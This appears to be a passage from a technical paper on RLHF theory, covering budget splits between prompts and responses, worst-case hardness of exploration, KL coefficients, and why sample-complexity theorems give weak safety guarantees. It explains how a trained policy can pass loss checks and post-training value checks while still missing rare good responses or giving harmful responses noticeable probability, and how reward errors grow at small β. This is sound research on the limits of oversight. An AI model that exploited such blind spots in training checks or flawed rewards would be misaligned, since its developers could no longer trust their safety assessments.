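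*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses how to divide a sampling budget between n prompts and K responses to each. Its error bound scales as 1/√n + 1/√(nK). If every response uses the same share of the budget and prompts use none, K = 1 is best. If reading a prompt uses ρ times as much of the budget as writing a response, minimising the bound gives K = ρ^(2/3), so K = 4 for ρ = 8. This result applies to averaging over prompts and responses. A learner that has to find a rare response to a particular prompt must sample far more responses to that prompt.

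The cost of best-of-285 also grows with the number of answers. At $0.001 per draw, a million answers cost $285,000, while filtering during training is a one-off expense.

### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained networks?

Theorems 2.1 and 4.1 show that no method can solve every problem efficiently. But a developer has only one model and one set of prompts, and may reasonably doubt that they resemble a problem built to encode a logic formula.

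The linear softmax model adds to this doubt because it freezes the features. Fine-tuning may do roughly the same, but it can also change the features, and a network that learns a technique on easy problems may then solve hard ones. Theorem 4.1 may not apply in that case, since a richer policy class could contain policies that target a chosen response. The coverage bound depends less on the policy class. It mainly requires that the responses a learner sees contain no information about the good one it hasn't seen. Whether real problems meet this requirement is an empirical question, and the gains on slightly longer mazes suggest that many do not.

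Gradient descent may minimise XPO's loss well enough in practice, as it usually does for neural networks, whose training is also intractable in the worst case. But success at minimising losses is poor evidence of successful exploration. In supervised learning, a failed run has a high loss on the training data or on held-out data, but a learner that is stuck on B can fit every label it has collected, and held-out responses from the same policy won't reveal the problem either. Success at minimising losses also has no bearing on the coverage bound, which holds even for learners with unlimited computing power.

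A stronger objection is that some rewards can be computed automatically with little compute. Theorem 4.1 excludes proper methods that are both fast and use few labels. If a label takes almost no compute, a developer can let the number of labels grow with C_cov, and passive exploration becomes a reasonable choice. Theorem 4.1 may therefore matter little in practice for mathematics with checkable answers. However, the developer still has to generate the samples, and some automatic rewards, such as formal verification, take a lot of compute.

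Some training runs use a very small KL coefficient, such as the 0.001 that Yue and colleagues tested, or none at all. At β = 0.001, the ceiling exp(1/β) no longer restricts C_cov in practice, so only the rarity of the best responses limits how poor coverage can be. But the lower bound for the strong oracle becomes weaker, because it requires about 1/β² features even by the better of the two estimates given earlier. At this β, that is a million features, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical hidden state. For learners that sample only from the reference policy, the bound holds with any number of features.

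Without a KL term, J_β is no longer the objective, so the theorems don't formally apply. But a run that stops early stays near the base model. With pass-or-fail rewards, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of success by 1/β, so a run that raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% has improved it as much as the optimal policy for β = 0.22 would. Removing the penalty also does little to help the model find its first good response.

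### Sample complexity and safety claims

A safety case might cite a theorem that a method finds a nearly optimal policy from a given number of labels. For XPO, the theorem describes the policy that globally minimises the loss in each round. If the conjecture behind Theorem 4.1 holds, no efficient algorithm can find that policy in general. A developer can collect the required number of labels, run gradient descent until the loss stops falling, and still end up with a different policy. The theorem also assumes realisability, which nobody can verify directly for a large network.

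A policy that meets the guarantee may still behave badly occasionally. A shortfall of ε in J_β means a KL divergence of ε/β from the optimal policy, and Liu shows that the same holds for whole sequences of decisions. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 0.1. If the optimal policy gives some harmful response a probability of one in a million, a policy within this divergence can give it 1.2%. To rule that out, a developer would need a much smaller ε or a separate test for the harmful behaviour.

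The reward may also be wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in a learned reward enter the optimal policy through a factor of exp(error/β), so a smaller β makes them more damaging. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel, but not if they share the same bias.

A developer can check part of the claim after training by estimating the optimal value β log Z from base-model samples and comparing it with the trained model's J_β. A large difference shows that training has failed, but a small one is less informative because the samples miss the same rare responses that training may have missed. In the example where C has probability 0.0001, a model stuck on B would usually pass this check with 1,000 samples, even though its J_β is 0.16 below the optimum.
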